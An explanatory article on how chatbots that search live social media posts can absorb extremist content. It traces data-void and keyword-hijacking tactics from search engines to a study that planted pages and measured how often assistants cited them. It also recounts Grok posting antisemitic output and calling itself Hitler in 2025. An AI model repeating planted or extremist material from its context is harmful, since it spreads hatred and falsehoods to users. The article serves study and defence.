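# Extremist posts as sources: how chatbots that read live social media can be contaminated

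## How assistants answer from live posts

In live retrieval, a system searches for recent posts or web pages when someone asks a question and gives the results to an AI model before it replies. Several widely used AI assistants now do this with social media. Grok, the assistant inside the social network X, can search posts written minutes earlier, and Meta's assistant draws on public posts from Meta's networks. Anyone can write a post, including members of extremist movements. When a search picks up their posts, the claims, vocabulary or tone can pass into the answer without any change to the model.

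### The model and the search tool

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the most likely next word or symbol, which is how X describes Grok on its help page. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. If asked about an event that happened after training ended, a model on its own can only guess or reply that it doesn't know.

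An assistant that can search has additional software around the model. When the model outputs a search request, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is continuing, which doesn't change the model's weights.

One sample question in *X Search*, SpaceXSI's guide for developers who build on Grok, is how people reacted to the launch of Starship, SpaceX's large rocket. (SpaceXSI is the current name of xAI, the company behind Grok. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026.) The sample restricts the search to posts from 28 to 30 September 2026. It uses Grok 4.7, which came out on 21 September, so the model's weights could not contain those reactions and any answer has to come from the search.

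Posts are also the best source for a question about how people are reacting to a rocket launch, because the posts are the reactions and a newspaper article would only summarize them. People who post about rockets are not a fair sample of the public, so the answer doesn't show what the public as a whole thinks. eWeek's *Grok Cheat Sheet* recommends Grok's search for public sentiment, breaking news and niche discussions that ordinary search engines miss. Breaking news is a harder case, because a post about an explosion on the launch pad is a stranger's testimony, and for the first hour there may be little else to read.

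That first hour is a large part of the commercial appeal. DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X* quotes the launch message for Grok, in which xAI called real-time knowledge of the world through X "a unique and fundamental advantage". Elon Musk, who founded xAI and owns X, hoped to go further and turn posts about the news into constantly updated summaries, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

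### From question to reply

The process starts with a question, which may be a message in a private chat, a comment under a post, or a standing instruction from a user.

The model then writes a search query, so the user does not choose the search terms. SpaceXSI gives Grok four functions: a keyword search, a "semantic" search that matches posts by meaning even when they share no words with the query, a search for users, and a "thread fetch" that returns a post with the posts above it and the replies below it. The model's output determines which functions run and how often. SpaceXSI warns developers that results vary for this reason, and two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different posts. The choice of terms matters most when few reliable people have written anything using a term, a gap researchers call a data void.

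The query searches an index, a database the platform has arranged for quick lookup. Grok's index covers public posts on X. X excludes posts from protected accounts, but no editor has to approve the rest.

A search usually matches more posts than a model can usefully read, so the software ranks them. Grok's keyword search can sort posts by Top or Latest. Latest puts a post from a minute ago ahead of a careful thread from yesterday. SpaceXSI does not explain in the guide how it computes Top.

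The top-ranked posts enter the context, which is all the text a model reads before it writes a reply. The context also holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the conversation so far and any thread in which the exchange takes place. The number of fetched posts is small. In one of SpaceXSI's samples, the assistant fetched 19 posts to answer a question about what SpaceX had posted on Starship in September, and there are 44 in a sample log of two searches. Those counts include parent posts and quoted posts, and a post counts twice if two searches return it, so the number of distinct posts may be even lower.

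Developers also have a financial reason to fetch even fewer posts. They pay five dollars per thousand posts, so the 44 posts cost 22 cents, and SpaceXSI advises anyone who wants to spend less to have the model fetch less. A cheaper answer therefore draws on fewer people's posts. By default the model reads only the text of a post, but developers can also let it view images and videos, in which case memes become part of the context too.

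The model writes its reply from all this, word by word, and cites posts it used. It has no separate process for facts, so it picks up a launch time from a post the same way it picks up a turn of phrase.

People can also question Grok in the comments under a post on X. Unlike an answer in a private chat, Grok's reply there becomes a post that other users can read, quote and share. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, therefore directs users to X's ordinary reporting tools when harmful output from Grok appears on X. SpaceXSI's guide mentions no rule that keeps Grok's own posts out of later searches, so one reply could in principle serve as a source for another, though how often that happens is unclear.

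### Two routes into the context

A post can reach the model because a search found it (the search route) or because it was in the thread where somebody tagged the bot (the thread route).

A hostile post reaches the bot through search only if it matches a query its writer never sees and ranks above other matching posts. It doesn't have to compete with other posts when a user asks the bot about it in a thread. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* notes that people on X often ask Grok about a post to check its claims, which the model cannot do without reading them. A filter that keeps a known extremist's posts out of search results is therefore of limited use when a user asks "is this true?" under one of those posts.

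A single answer can also combine these routes. A bot tagged under a post may then search for more posts, and that search may end in a thread fetch, which retrieves a post and its replies, regardless of who wrote them. Developers can limit keyword and semantic searches by account and date, but SpaceXSI states that these limits do not apply to thread fetches.

Meta has also begun to build the thread route. On 12 May 2026, it updated *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) to announce a test in which people can mention its assistant in posts and replies on Threads, Meta's rival to X. The first users were in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, according to Social Media Today. At the same time, Meta was testing private "side chats", in which the assistant answers from a group chat's messages, written by people the user presumably knows.

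### Which assistants read live posts

Grok has the most direct access, because the same corporate group runs both the assistant and X. X states on its help page that Grok can search public posts and the web in real time, and that it determines whether a question needs a search. Outside developers can buy access to the same search through SpaceXSI.

Grok Bot, available since August 2026, is an agent that works through tasks on its own computer and keeps going when the user is away. On 29 August, SpaceXSI announced that it had integrated the bot more tightly with X ("Grok Bot now works with X", 2026). X described the function more fully in October, suggesting that users ask the bot to "follow a breaking story" or send a weekly roundup of their industry (Hutchinson, *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, 2026). The function is open to all users and needs no special set-up. Such a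 bot may search many times after a single instruction, with nobody looking at the posts as they come in. Version 1.0, announced on 2 November, lets a team share a bot and use it in Slack or Microsoft Teams, so what it picks up can reach a whole office (SpaceXSI, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0*, 2026).

Meta's assistant reads posts on Meta's own networks. Meta says the assistant can show public posts from locals when someone looks up a place, and that it draws on what people have been posting when someone asks about a trending topic. In June 2026 Meta added AI Mode, a search tab on Facebook that answers questions from public content. TechRepublic's *Meta’s New Facebook ‘AI Mode’ Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts* raised the question of how reliable answers based on user posts can be. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark gives no figure for how soon after publication a post can appear in an answer,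 so "live" describes Meta's assistant less precisely than it does Grok.

The evidence for ChatGPT is older. In 2024, OpenAI announced that it would use Reddit's Data API, a feed for other companies' software, to bring real-time Reddit content into ChatGPT, especially on recent topics. It is uncertain whether the 2024 terms still hold. Fortune (2024) reported that the licences Reddit had signed before that announcement ran for two to three years, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes investors' disappointment last August when Reddit had no new licences to announce.

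Other assistants can read X if their users set this up. The Next Web's *X launches hosted MCP server* (2026) reported on 30 June that X had opened a connection for outside AI tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other services. It lets tools such as Anthropic's Claude and the programming tool Cursor search the full archive of posts. X requires each user to register a developer app first, which will limit how many people use the connection. Claude can't search X this way for users who haven't registered one.

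Ordinary web search, which most assistants have, can also return posts, since a public forum thread is a web page. Many websites have an editor, or at least a record that a search company can judge, whereas a post is backed only by the account that published it, which may be a day old.

### Extremist content and contamination

Extremist content here means content that promotes, justifies or denies hatred or violence against a group, such as Holocaust denial or a call to attack mosques. Legal definitions vary. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) point out in *Beyond the pale* that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom bans extremist speech as such, but that the British government has an official definition because it promises not to fund extremists or give them a platform.

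Nikolaev and Mattheis tested the British definition alongside two from researchers. The British one covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create the conditions for either. J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's definition is a long list of traits, such as fanaticism and contempt for pluralism. When they had a language model, Gemma 4, go through the same 200,000 documents under each definition, it flagged 301 under Berger's, 205 under Schmid's and 195 under the British one. The working definition above would give a different count again, because it excludes some texts that the British one includes, such as a manifesto for abolishing parliament that names no enemy group.

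A reply is contaminated when it contains extremist claims, vocabulary, tone or sources that came from the context. A chatbot can produce an antisemitic sentence because it read one in a retrieved post or in the thread where somebody tagged the chatbot, because of something in its training, or because its system prompt steered it toward one. Only the first of these is contamination. A reply that quotes a slogan to explain and reject it does not count, because it does not promote the slogan.

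Factual error is a broader category than contamination, and a reply can have either problem without the other. X warns that Grok may confidently state false things or summarise badly, and a model can garble a harmless post about a train timetable. A reply that gives a correct crime figure in the vocabulary of people who want a minority expelled is contaminated, even though a fact-checker would pass the figure.

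State propaganda differs from extremist material in its origin, because a government, or someone working for one, puts it out to serve the government's ends. It may contain no hatred of any group, as with a planted story about an enemy's losses in a war. A neo-Nazi with forty followers can post extremist material with no state behind him. Some material is both extremist and state propaganda, as when a government spreads hatred of a minority through accounts that pose as ordinary citizens.

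### Retrieval and training

Social media posts also reach models through training, which the companies treat as separate from live search. X lets people opt out of having their public posts used to train Grok, but Grok can still find those posts when it searches. To prevent both uses, a user has to protect the account. Meta also lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the data it uses to develop its models.

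An August 2026 study by Nikolaev and Mattheis estimates how much extremist text is in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text used to train the OLMo family of models. They drew 200,000 documents at random and had several language models flag the extremist ones. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked the flagged documents. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts still flagged after both steps. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing. Six more were hate speech without such a narrative. The rest were mostly news reports, violent or highly partisan texts, and discussions too local to judge.

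The models had been right about roughly half of the texts, so the two researchers estimate that the sample contains about 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. They call this a lower bound because they had no practical way to recheck the documents the models had not flagged. Dolma has about five billion documents that are not computer code, so the same rate would mean about 2.5 million such documents. Even if that were a tenfold overcount, there would still be hundreds of thousands.

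The figure is rough because it depends on one person's reading of 30 texts, and it includes hate speech. Counting only the ten texts with extremist narratives lowers the rate to closer to 1 in 3,000. None of the 30 contained jihadist narratives, and the researchers think this may be because platforms enforce their rules more strictly against listed terrorist organisations. Still, even a rough figure is enough to show that a model can be trained on extremist writing before it runs its first search.

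The rate of extremist material in training data does very little to predict what a live search will return. A training document is one of billions whose effects blend together in the model's weights, while a retrieved post may be one of only twenty the model reads, selected because it matched the question. Extremist posts could make up none of those twenty for a query about train times and most of them for a slogan that only one movement uses.

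This also makes it hard to tell from a reply alone where an extremist phrase came from. A developer who uses SpaceXSI's search gets a record of each call the model made, but someone reading a reply on X sees only the reply, the thread above it and perhaps some citations. Most people who read Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 saw them this way.

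## How search engines were gamed through sparse and fresh content

Search engines had this weakness years before chatbots could search. They return the best match they have, and for some searches every match is bad. In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd (who writes the name in lower case) noticed that people were exploiting this. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls reading forums whose members wanted to "pwn" Google, slang for defeating it, by capturing terms that few people used. At Bing, Golebiewski saw conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the same technique. He called the gaps they exploited data voids.

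### Why sparse results are easy to take over

A search engine ranks pages by many signals, such as the words on a page, the text of links that point to it and the behaviour of earlier searchers. For "basketball", it has an enormous number of pages to choose from and a long record of what people wanted. It has far less to use for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people that Golebiewski and boyd (2018) looked up in *Data Voids*. Most of the first page of results came from weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Bing had so few searches for the name in February 2018 that Golebiewski and boyd thought they had probably made them all themselves. Anyone who wrote some new pages about the town and did a little search engine optimisation (adjusting pages so that they rank higher) could have reached the first page, and less than 3%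 of Bing searches lead to a second.

A 2004 contest had already tested which page Google would rank first for a new term. The company DarkBlue announced a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web, "nigritude ultramarine", and offered prizes for the top Google result. Optimisation specialists flooded the web with the phrase, but they lost to Anil Dash, a blogger who wrote one post and asked readers to link to it. Google counted links as votes, and Dash's blog already had a good reputation. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), his post was still the top result fifteen years later.

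So a reputable site can reach the top of the results in a data void if someone there knows the void exists and writes for it. Dash knew because the organisers had announced the phrase, but a newspaper editor gets no such notice of a slogan circulating on a white nationalist forum. When Golebiewski and boyd were studying the problem, search engines did not display a warning when there was too little information to answer a query, although Google has since added warning banners to some searches.

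### Five kinds of gap

The 2018 paper described three kinds of data void. A longer version (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) distinguishes five, which differ in who creates the void and how long it lasts.

Breaking news creates an unplanned gap in search results. After a shooting, thousands of people search for a name that almost nobody had written about the day before, and reporters need time to find out what happened. People who don't check their claims can publish at once, and their posts rank high because there is nothing better to put above them. Golebiewski and boyd's main example is Sutherland Springs, Texas, where a gunman killed 26 people at a church on 5 November 2017. A loose network of people set out to connect the town, and then the gunman, with "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. According to the account that Nieman Lab quotes, they began on Twitter and Reddit because they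 knew that Google and Bing promote posts from those sites when there is nothing else to show. Some also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions.

Within hours "Antifa" had reached the first page of results and the list of suggested searches. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages shorten long headlines and cut this one to "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". Search engines give news sites more weight than tweets, so the article strengthened the connection it was reporting on. Gaps in search results like this one close on their own once enough reliable coverage exists.

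Strategic new terms work more slowly, because manipulators choose a phrase and build up pages around it before trying to get it into the news. "Crisis actors" is the best-known case. Golebiewski and boyd credit conspiracy forums with coining the phrase after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. According to the Assembly Fellowship (2020), a programme at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, crisis actors were originally people who played victims in emergency training, and conspiracy theorists took over the term to claim that real victims were acting. Conspiracy theorists had been filling the search results for years when another school shooting, at Parkland, Florida, brought the phrase to national television in 2018. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked David Hogg, a student there, about the theory so that Hogg could deny it. Other outlets picked up the phrase and their audiences searched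 for it. The conspiracy pages ranked first because they were old and well connected, which usually helps a page rank, and because hardly any news organisation had used the phrase before.

When respectable writers stop using an outdated term that some of the public still searches for, they leave a gap in the search results. Newspapers, for example, may have dropped an old name for an ethnic minority decades ago. Manipulators have plenty of time to fill such a gap, and search engines' reliance on freshness helps them. A hateful page from last month can rank above a sound article that nobody has updated in fifteen years.

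Fragmented concepts arise when manipulators build a separate body of pages around one set of words for a subject. People who search in those words never see the same material as people who look up the same subject in different words. This happens even when the ranking works well, since each person gets pages that match what they typed. To join the two sets of results, a company would have to decide that people who use one side's political vocabulary should also see pages that use the other's.

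Problematic queries come from the searchers. Few people begin a search with "Jews are", and those who do are often hostile. Bing drew its suggestions from earlier searches, so it showed hostile suggestions to the next person who typed the phrase. Golebiewski and boyd think the prejudice of ordinary users contributed much more to this than campaigns by hate groups did. Bing has since restricted suggestions for that phrase. The search results are harder to improve, because reputable publishers rarely write pages that respond to insults.

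Golebiewski and boyd say search companies can deal with problematic queries and outdated terms more easily than with new terms or breaking news. One likely reason is that a bad result for an old query stays up long enough for somebody to notice it. Of the five types of data void, breaking news is the closest to live retrieval because it is where posts written minutes ago matter most. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) applies all five types to chatbots that search the web.

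### "Black on white crime"

Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, on 17 June 2015. He wrote in a manifesto that his turn to white supremacy began with a Google search. After reading the Wikipedia article on Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman had shot dead in 2012, Roof typed "black on white crime" into Google. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, and had page after page about murders of white people by Black people.

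Golebiewski and boyd consider this a classic data void. They write that nobody outside white supremacist circles made websites using that phrase. Plenty of reliable information existed about crime and race in the United States, but criminologists and statisticians use other words, so a search for the slogan was unlikely to bring it up. After the murders, news reports about the manifesto gave search engines other results to show. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks", and began filling its search results.

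The search results' contribution to the murders is much less certain. Heidi Beirich of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, blamed the murders in part on the way Google's algorithm can shape "fragile minds", in a video quoted in SPLC's *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018). Google keeps the details of its ranking secret, and a more cautious radio report carried by KIOS (2017) concluded that nobody can know what Roof saw on the results page. The only account is Roof's own, given to explain why he had killed nine people. In the later retrospective, boyd also warns against treating exposure as a sufficient cause, because people who feel isolated or disillusioned are easier to recruit by any means. It is safer to say that anyone who searched for the phrase before June 2015 was likely to land on white supremacist sites,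 because so few other sites used it.

It is also unclear where Roof got the phrase. Golebiewski and boyd say extremists place such terms as bait where curious people will come across them, and they name Wikipedia as the place in Roof's case. Roof was vaguer, telling the FBI that after he read the article, "for some reason it made me type in the words".

### Priming and keyword hijacking

Priming means encouraging people to search for a term after filling its results with one's own content. In Golebiewski and boyd's example of a small Texas town, someone could build a striking website about the place, then mention its name on talk radio or edit Wikipedia to say that a well-known person comes from there.

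In April 2019 a prominent conservative organisation in the United States tweeted a photograph of activists, one of whom was holding a beach ball with "Google Kalergi Plan" written on it. The "Kalergi Plan" is an antisemitic conspiracy theory in which a Jewish elite uses immigration to replace white Europeans. *Data Voids and the Google This Ploy* (Caulfield, 2019) uses the picture to show how extremists exploit data voids. The trick works whether or not the person who tweeted the photograph had noticed the words. They look harmless to anyone who has never heard of the theory, and people who search for them out of curiosity get the explanation from whoever has written the most about it.

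Francesca Tripodi studied priming in *The Propagandists' Playbook* (2022), a book on how conservative elites in the United States manipulate search. According to Tripodi, political operators exploited the way evangelical Christians look for information. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025) summarise why priming works: people regard what they find by searching as authentic because they found it themselves. Priming would also work on someone who asks a chatbot about the planted phrase, as long as the model keeps that phrase in its search query.

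Keyword hijackers fill the results for a term that people already search or follow, such as a politician's name or a hashtag, so they don't need a gap in the results or an invented phrase. In *Truthy*, Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2011) found an example in the 2010 Senate race in Delaware. A network of about ten automated accounts posted thousands of tweets that smeared the Democratic candidate, Chris Coons, and linked to a single website. Whoever ran the network added different hashtags to duplicate tweets, which put them in front of different audiences and made the duplication harder for Twitter to detect.

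A hijacker needs many posts to compete on a busy hashtag, while a few are enough on a rarely used term, but few people will see them. Breaking news removes this trade-off for a few hours, because a name that few people had posted about suddenly has a large audience and still has hardly any competing posts.

### The Massachusetts Senate race, 2010

Google began showing tweets near the top of its results in December 2009, following Bing. The feature, called real-time search, displayed posts within minutes of publication. A month later, Massachusetts held a special election for the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat, and two computer scientists at Wellesley College spent the week before the vote collecting every tweet that mentioned either candidate. Their paper, *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes* (Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2010), argued that real-time search was putting lies and fabricated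 content on the first page of results, which they would not otherwise have reached.

Their evidence included Google's results on 12 January for Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate, which contained tweets attacking her from accounts with no particular standing. Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) later explained in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* how political propagandists got the tweets there. Google selected recent tweets, so supporters of one candidate posted the same messages over and over to keep them recent. This would have annoyed their followers, but it was aimed at Google and Bing and the people who searched there.

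The attack that made the study well known came three days later, on 15 January. Someone created nine Twitter accounts in 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyCatholic". The accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users in 138 minutes. Every tweet linked to a website registered the same day, which used recordings of a Coakley speech out of context to falsely claim that she opposed letting Catholics work in emergency rooms.

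New accounts have no followers, so an ordinary tweet from one would have gone unread. The nine accounts instead sent replies to people already interested in the race, 96% of whom had tweeted about it in the few hours before the attack. A quarter of the recipients, 143 people, retweeted the message. The researchers estimated that these 143 had 61,732 followers in total, which is an upper limit on the number of people who saw the retweets in their feeds. Twitter noticed the automation and suspended all nine accounts. Coakley lost, but according to Science News, it was impossible to say whether the attack influenced the result.

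Ratkiewicz and colleagues state that the smear also reached Google, where retweets by real users carried the link into the real-time results for the candidate's name. Mustafaraj and Metaxas are less direct. The results page they reproduce is from before the nine accounts existed, so it is evidence of the repeated tweets but not of the later attack. However, they tested how Google filtered tweets and found that it left out accounts that behaved like spammers but showed retweets of the same spam by people it had no reason to suspect. The smear could therefore reach the results through the 143 retweeters, even after the original accounts were suspended, because at that time a retweet survived the deletion of the tweet it copied.

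The smear was an ordinary political lie, unrelated to extremism. It is still the nearest precedent for contamination through live search because unknown accounts could reach strangers within minutes by posting fresh content and persuading a few real people to repeat it.

Google withdrew the feature for several years after concluding, according to Mustafaraj and Metaxas, that anonymous accounts did not deserve such a prominent place. When tweets returned, a search for a person brought up that person's own tweets. Mustafaraj and Metaxas called this "a great improvement" in March 2017, because strangers could no longer push an attack to the top of the results for another person's name.

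### "Popular on Twitter", 2017

Eight months later, on the evening of 5 November 2017, people who searched Google for Devin Patrick Kelley, the Sutherland Springs gunman, again saw strangers' tweets near the top of the results, in a box labelled "Popular on Twitter" directly below the news stories. Gizmodo's *Once Again, Google Promoted Disinformation and Propaganda After a Mass Shooting* lists some of them. One tweet said Kelley belonged to a group that supported Bernie Sanders. Others said he was a member of Antifa, a Muslim convert, or a man whose real name was "Samir Al-Hajeeda". The box also included a post by Paul Joseph Watson of the conspiracy site Infowars. Kelley was a former member of the US Air Force whom a court martial had convicted in 2012, and officials said he did not appear to have links with any organised terrorist group.

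Most of these claims were partisan. Those about a Muslim convert come closest to extremist content because they encouraged readers to blame a religious minority for a massacre it had nothing to do with.

Google replied the next day that its own ranking algorithms had selected the tweets, that the selection was "changing second by second", and that the box appeared below news sources on the page. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, told Gizmodo that Google ranked the tweets itself rather than just passing on what Twitter recommended, and that it was unhappy with the result. He also pointed out that the box became more trustworthy as reliable sources wrote about the gunman.

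That is probably true, but the improvement came too late for many of the people who searched. Golebiewski and boyd's chart of Bing searches for "Sutherland Springs" shows a sharp peak after the shooting, with very few searches before it or once the news had passed. Because the box improves as reporting accumulates, it is at its worst when the peak begins. Placing news first on the page is not much of a safeguard either. A month earlier, after the mass shooting in Las Vegas, Google's Top Stories section had linked to the far-right board /pol/ on the forum 4chan, whose users had identified the wrong man as the killer.

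Google promised to improve how it ranked tweets, and Sullivan said staff were watching the results in real time and would keep adjusting them. Search Engine Land's *Google promises to improve accuracy of tweets shown in search results* reported that Sullivan also wanted to improve the suggested searches. Google named no specific change in its statement, so outsiders could not check whether it had fixed the cause or only the searches that had embarrassed it.

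### Simulating an attack and a response

Golebiewski and boyd propose filling data voids with good content. They argue that removing bad pages is not enough because new ones can take their place as long as nothing better exists. A fact-checking group with twenty articles and a small budget, for example, would still need to decide which to publish first. Mannino and colleagues tried to answer that question with a simulation, first presented in a 2024 conference paper.

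They first measured which side was ahead with a score that adds up 1/rank for each side's pages. A page in first place is worth 1, a page in second place 1/2, and a page in tenth place 1/10. The top two places together are worth 1.5, slightly more than places three to ten combined, which are worth about 1.43. This weighting fits how few results most people look at.

Mannino and colleagues tested the score on the case of Nellie Ohr, whose name began to circulate in mid-2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia, in which Ohr's husband was involved. Followers of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, were among the first to spread claims about Ohr, on Reddit and Twitter, before any authoritative source had written much. In 2018 influential conservative outlets repeated the name many times. The researchers ran Google searches restricted to successive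 dates, had ChatGPT sort the top 50 results by side, and plotted each side's score. Pages promoting the conspiracy theory filled the results first. Pages rebutting it then climbed, and the two sides alternated in the lead for about two years before the ranking settled. The rebuttals scored highest when large news organisations such as The New York Times covered the story. Date-restricted searches only approximate what people saw at the time, because Google computes them with today's index.

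In the simulation, a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" each have a fixed stock of pages. On every turn each can add one page to a miniature web or skip the turn, the program recalculates the search ranking, and the side with the higher score is winning. Influential pages cost more to use. Wikipedia pages stand in for the web. The mitigator can follow one of three strategies:

- **Random:** publish any page from the stock.
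- **Greedy:** publish the page with the best combination of relevance and influence first.
- **Multiobjective:** do the same, but subtract something for cost.

In the early turns, an aggressive strategy outperformed the random strategy 95% of the time. The multiobjective strategy suited mitigators with little money. The greedy strategy requires access to influential pages, which a small fact-checking group might get by joining with others, linking to one another's work or finding a well-known sponsor.

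The 95% figure compares a sensible order of publication with a random one, so a mitigator can beat the random strategy and still lose to the disinformer. The simulation also makes the mitigator's task easier than it is in practice, because the mitigator knows from the start which search terms are under attack and can publish from the first turn. At Sutherland Springs the attackers had several hours with almost no opposition, and with "crisis actors" they had years. The simulation does support the claim that, once a mitigator has found a void, publishing the strongest pages first usually works better than publishing from the same stock in random order.

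### Sparse results, recency and popularity as ranking signals

A high rank means that a page did better than the other pages available, so it is weak evidence of quality when there are few others. The same is true on social networks, where a search usually covers only what people have posted on that network. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data from social media*, a 2026 study, measured how the credibility of content about Covid vaccines changed in periods when people wanted more information than was being posted. During these periods, the share of highly credible content fell from 33.7% to 20.8% on Facebook and from 31.6% to 23.9% on Twitter, while highly unreliable content rose. Some of the periods lasted for weeks, the longest for 29 days. The percentages describe what people posted, so a search that ranked posts well could still have put the highly credible ones first.

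Recency is a reasonable signal for a question about today's news, but it is the easiest one to fake. Anyone can write a new post and keep it recent by posting it again, as the propagandists in Massachusetts did. Popularity is harder to fake, because other people have to respond. The best measurement of the difference comes from *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012), a study of an attack in which thousands of fake accounts tried to drown out political discussion on Twitter during protests over an election. Across 1.1 million searches, Twitter's relevance ranking returned 53% fewer tweets from the bots than a newest-first list did, and 64% fewer among the top five results, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. The relevance ranking took account of a tweet's popularity and of connections between the searcher and the author,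 and mass-produced tweets that nobody had shared did badly on both.

Those bots produced junk that nobody wanted to share. Popularity protects much less against a false claim that real people like, and a quarter of the people who received the smear against Coakley passed it on. The tweets about Kelley came through a box meant to show what was popular, and Gizmodo observed that such boxes often pick up inflammatory posts because those posts play to readers' prejudices.

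## How a hostile post is selected as a source

Someone who games a search engine tries to get material near the top of a page that people will read. To game an assistant, they have to get it into the context, which only the model reads, while the user sees a finished answer. Michele Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi argue in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that this makes data voids more dangerous, because a fluent answer hides the odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums that would alert people to a problem on a results page.

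Their paper's threat model describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker can and cannot do. An attack succeeds if an assistant uses the planted content, cites it, or merely lists a link to it. The attacker can publish on the open web but has no access to the model, its training or the search engine. With a few changes, the same threat model fits social media posts.

### What the attacker controls and what the user adds

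An attacker chooses a post's wording, when to publish it and how many accounts to use. They partly control its engagement (likes, reposts and replies), because they can buy some and ask allies for more.

An attacker does not control the query, which the model writes. Guerra and colleagues had an unusually good view of ChatGPT's queries because data behind its web interface exposed them, but they could not find a reliable rule for how the model composed them. (They reported the exposure to OpenAI.) The attacker also does not control the system prompt, the platform's moderation or what other people post.

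The attacker also does not control the search settings. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, under the username simonw (2025), published a description of Grok's search tool that Grok had produced on request. According to the description, a keyword search returns ten posts sorted by Top unless the model chooses otherwise. The model can also require a minimum number of likes, reposts or replies, and the sample query sets a minimum of ten likes. That query would miss a new post with no likes, while a search sorted by Latest might put the same post first. A model can describe its own tools incorrectly, and the settings may have changed since.

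Most of the words in the query come from the user's question. Guerra and colleagues assume that somebody has already primed the user. In their example, a parent who has heard about "Ulvexa", a made-up supplement, asks an assistant whether it is safe for children. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would probably never see the attacker's page, because the question doesn't contain the planted word.

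On X, users can also supply the post by tagging Grok in a reply to it. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts under which users had tagged Grok, mostly to get information or check a claim. Only 4.9% of these posts had received a Community Note, a short comment that X's volunteer contributors can write about a misleading post.

### Campaigns, opportunists and ordinary talk

A coordinated campaign can prepare a phrase in advance, run many accounts and choose when to post, as the people behind nine Twitter accounts did when they attacked Martha Coakley in 2010. But coordination leaves traces that a platform can look for, such as identical texts and accounts created within minutes of one another. Twitter suspended all nine accounts.

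An opportunist acts without preparation. After a shooting, someone with an established account and a grudge against a minority posts that the gunman belonged to that minority, and may well believe it. The opportunist's advantage lasts only until reporters and officials fill the data void. But software that looks for bots won't flag the post, because the account and the people sharing it are real.

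Members of extremist movements probably write most of their posts for each other, not for assistants, and they use their own vocabulary. If a user asks about one of their slogans and the model searches for it, their posts are likely to be the closest match. The context may then contain the same posts that a campaign would have tried to put there, even though there is no attacker as the threat model defines one.

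In July 2025, Grok was giving its surname as Hitler. xAI responded by adding an instruction to Grok's system prompt, which Willison quotes on his weblog, that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity and preferences. xAI also instructed Grok to avoid searching for the answers to such questions. People who post jokes and complaints about Grok are usually writing for each other, but a search for Grok's name can return their posts.

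Removing coordinated accounts does not stop opportunists or ordinary members of a movement. Filling a data void with reliable material helps against all three, if somebody knows the void exists. This is easiest with a slogan that a movement has used for years and hardest in the first hour after an attack.

### An experiment with 56 invented topics

To test how often planted content gets through, Guerra and colleagues invented false claims, published a page about each and asked assistants about them. Two of the researchers drafted 90 ideas. The others discarded any that were risky, unclear or already covered elsewhere, which left 56. These were about business, health, law, politics and technology, and the researchers spread them fairly evenly over the five types of data void.

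The claims were deliberately harmless. One, attached to the Singapore Airshow of 2026, was that small aircraft are always red. Another described "algorithmic sanctuary zones", where nobody may use sensors or tracking. A third was that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside. Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT the questions for 23 of the topics. It replied that it had no information about the claim in 17 cases and connected the question to a real concept in the other six.

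Each topic got a single web page. It contained made-up names and details that the researchers could recognise in an answer, such as a study by a nonexistent "Prof. Benji Nato". They gave the pages one of three levels of visibility:

- **High:** 20 pages on a website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically.
- **Medium:** 21 pages on new sites, which the researchers submitted to Google themselves.
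- **Low:** 15 pages on new sites, which they left for search engines to find.

They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of 56 topics, using a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of each question. They collected all 504 responses 25 days after the pages went online. By then, more than 80% of the topics had the same outcome from one day to the next on every assistant.

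The planted content appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. In 144 of them the assistant cited the page, in five it used the content without a citation, and in seven it only listed the link. None of the 135 responses about low-visibility pages contained anything from them. Among medium- and high-visibility pages the success rate was 42.3%, but it varied a great deal between assistants:

| Visibility of the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
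|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| Medium | 14% | 43% | 30% |
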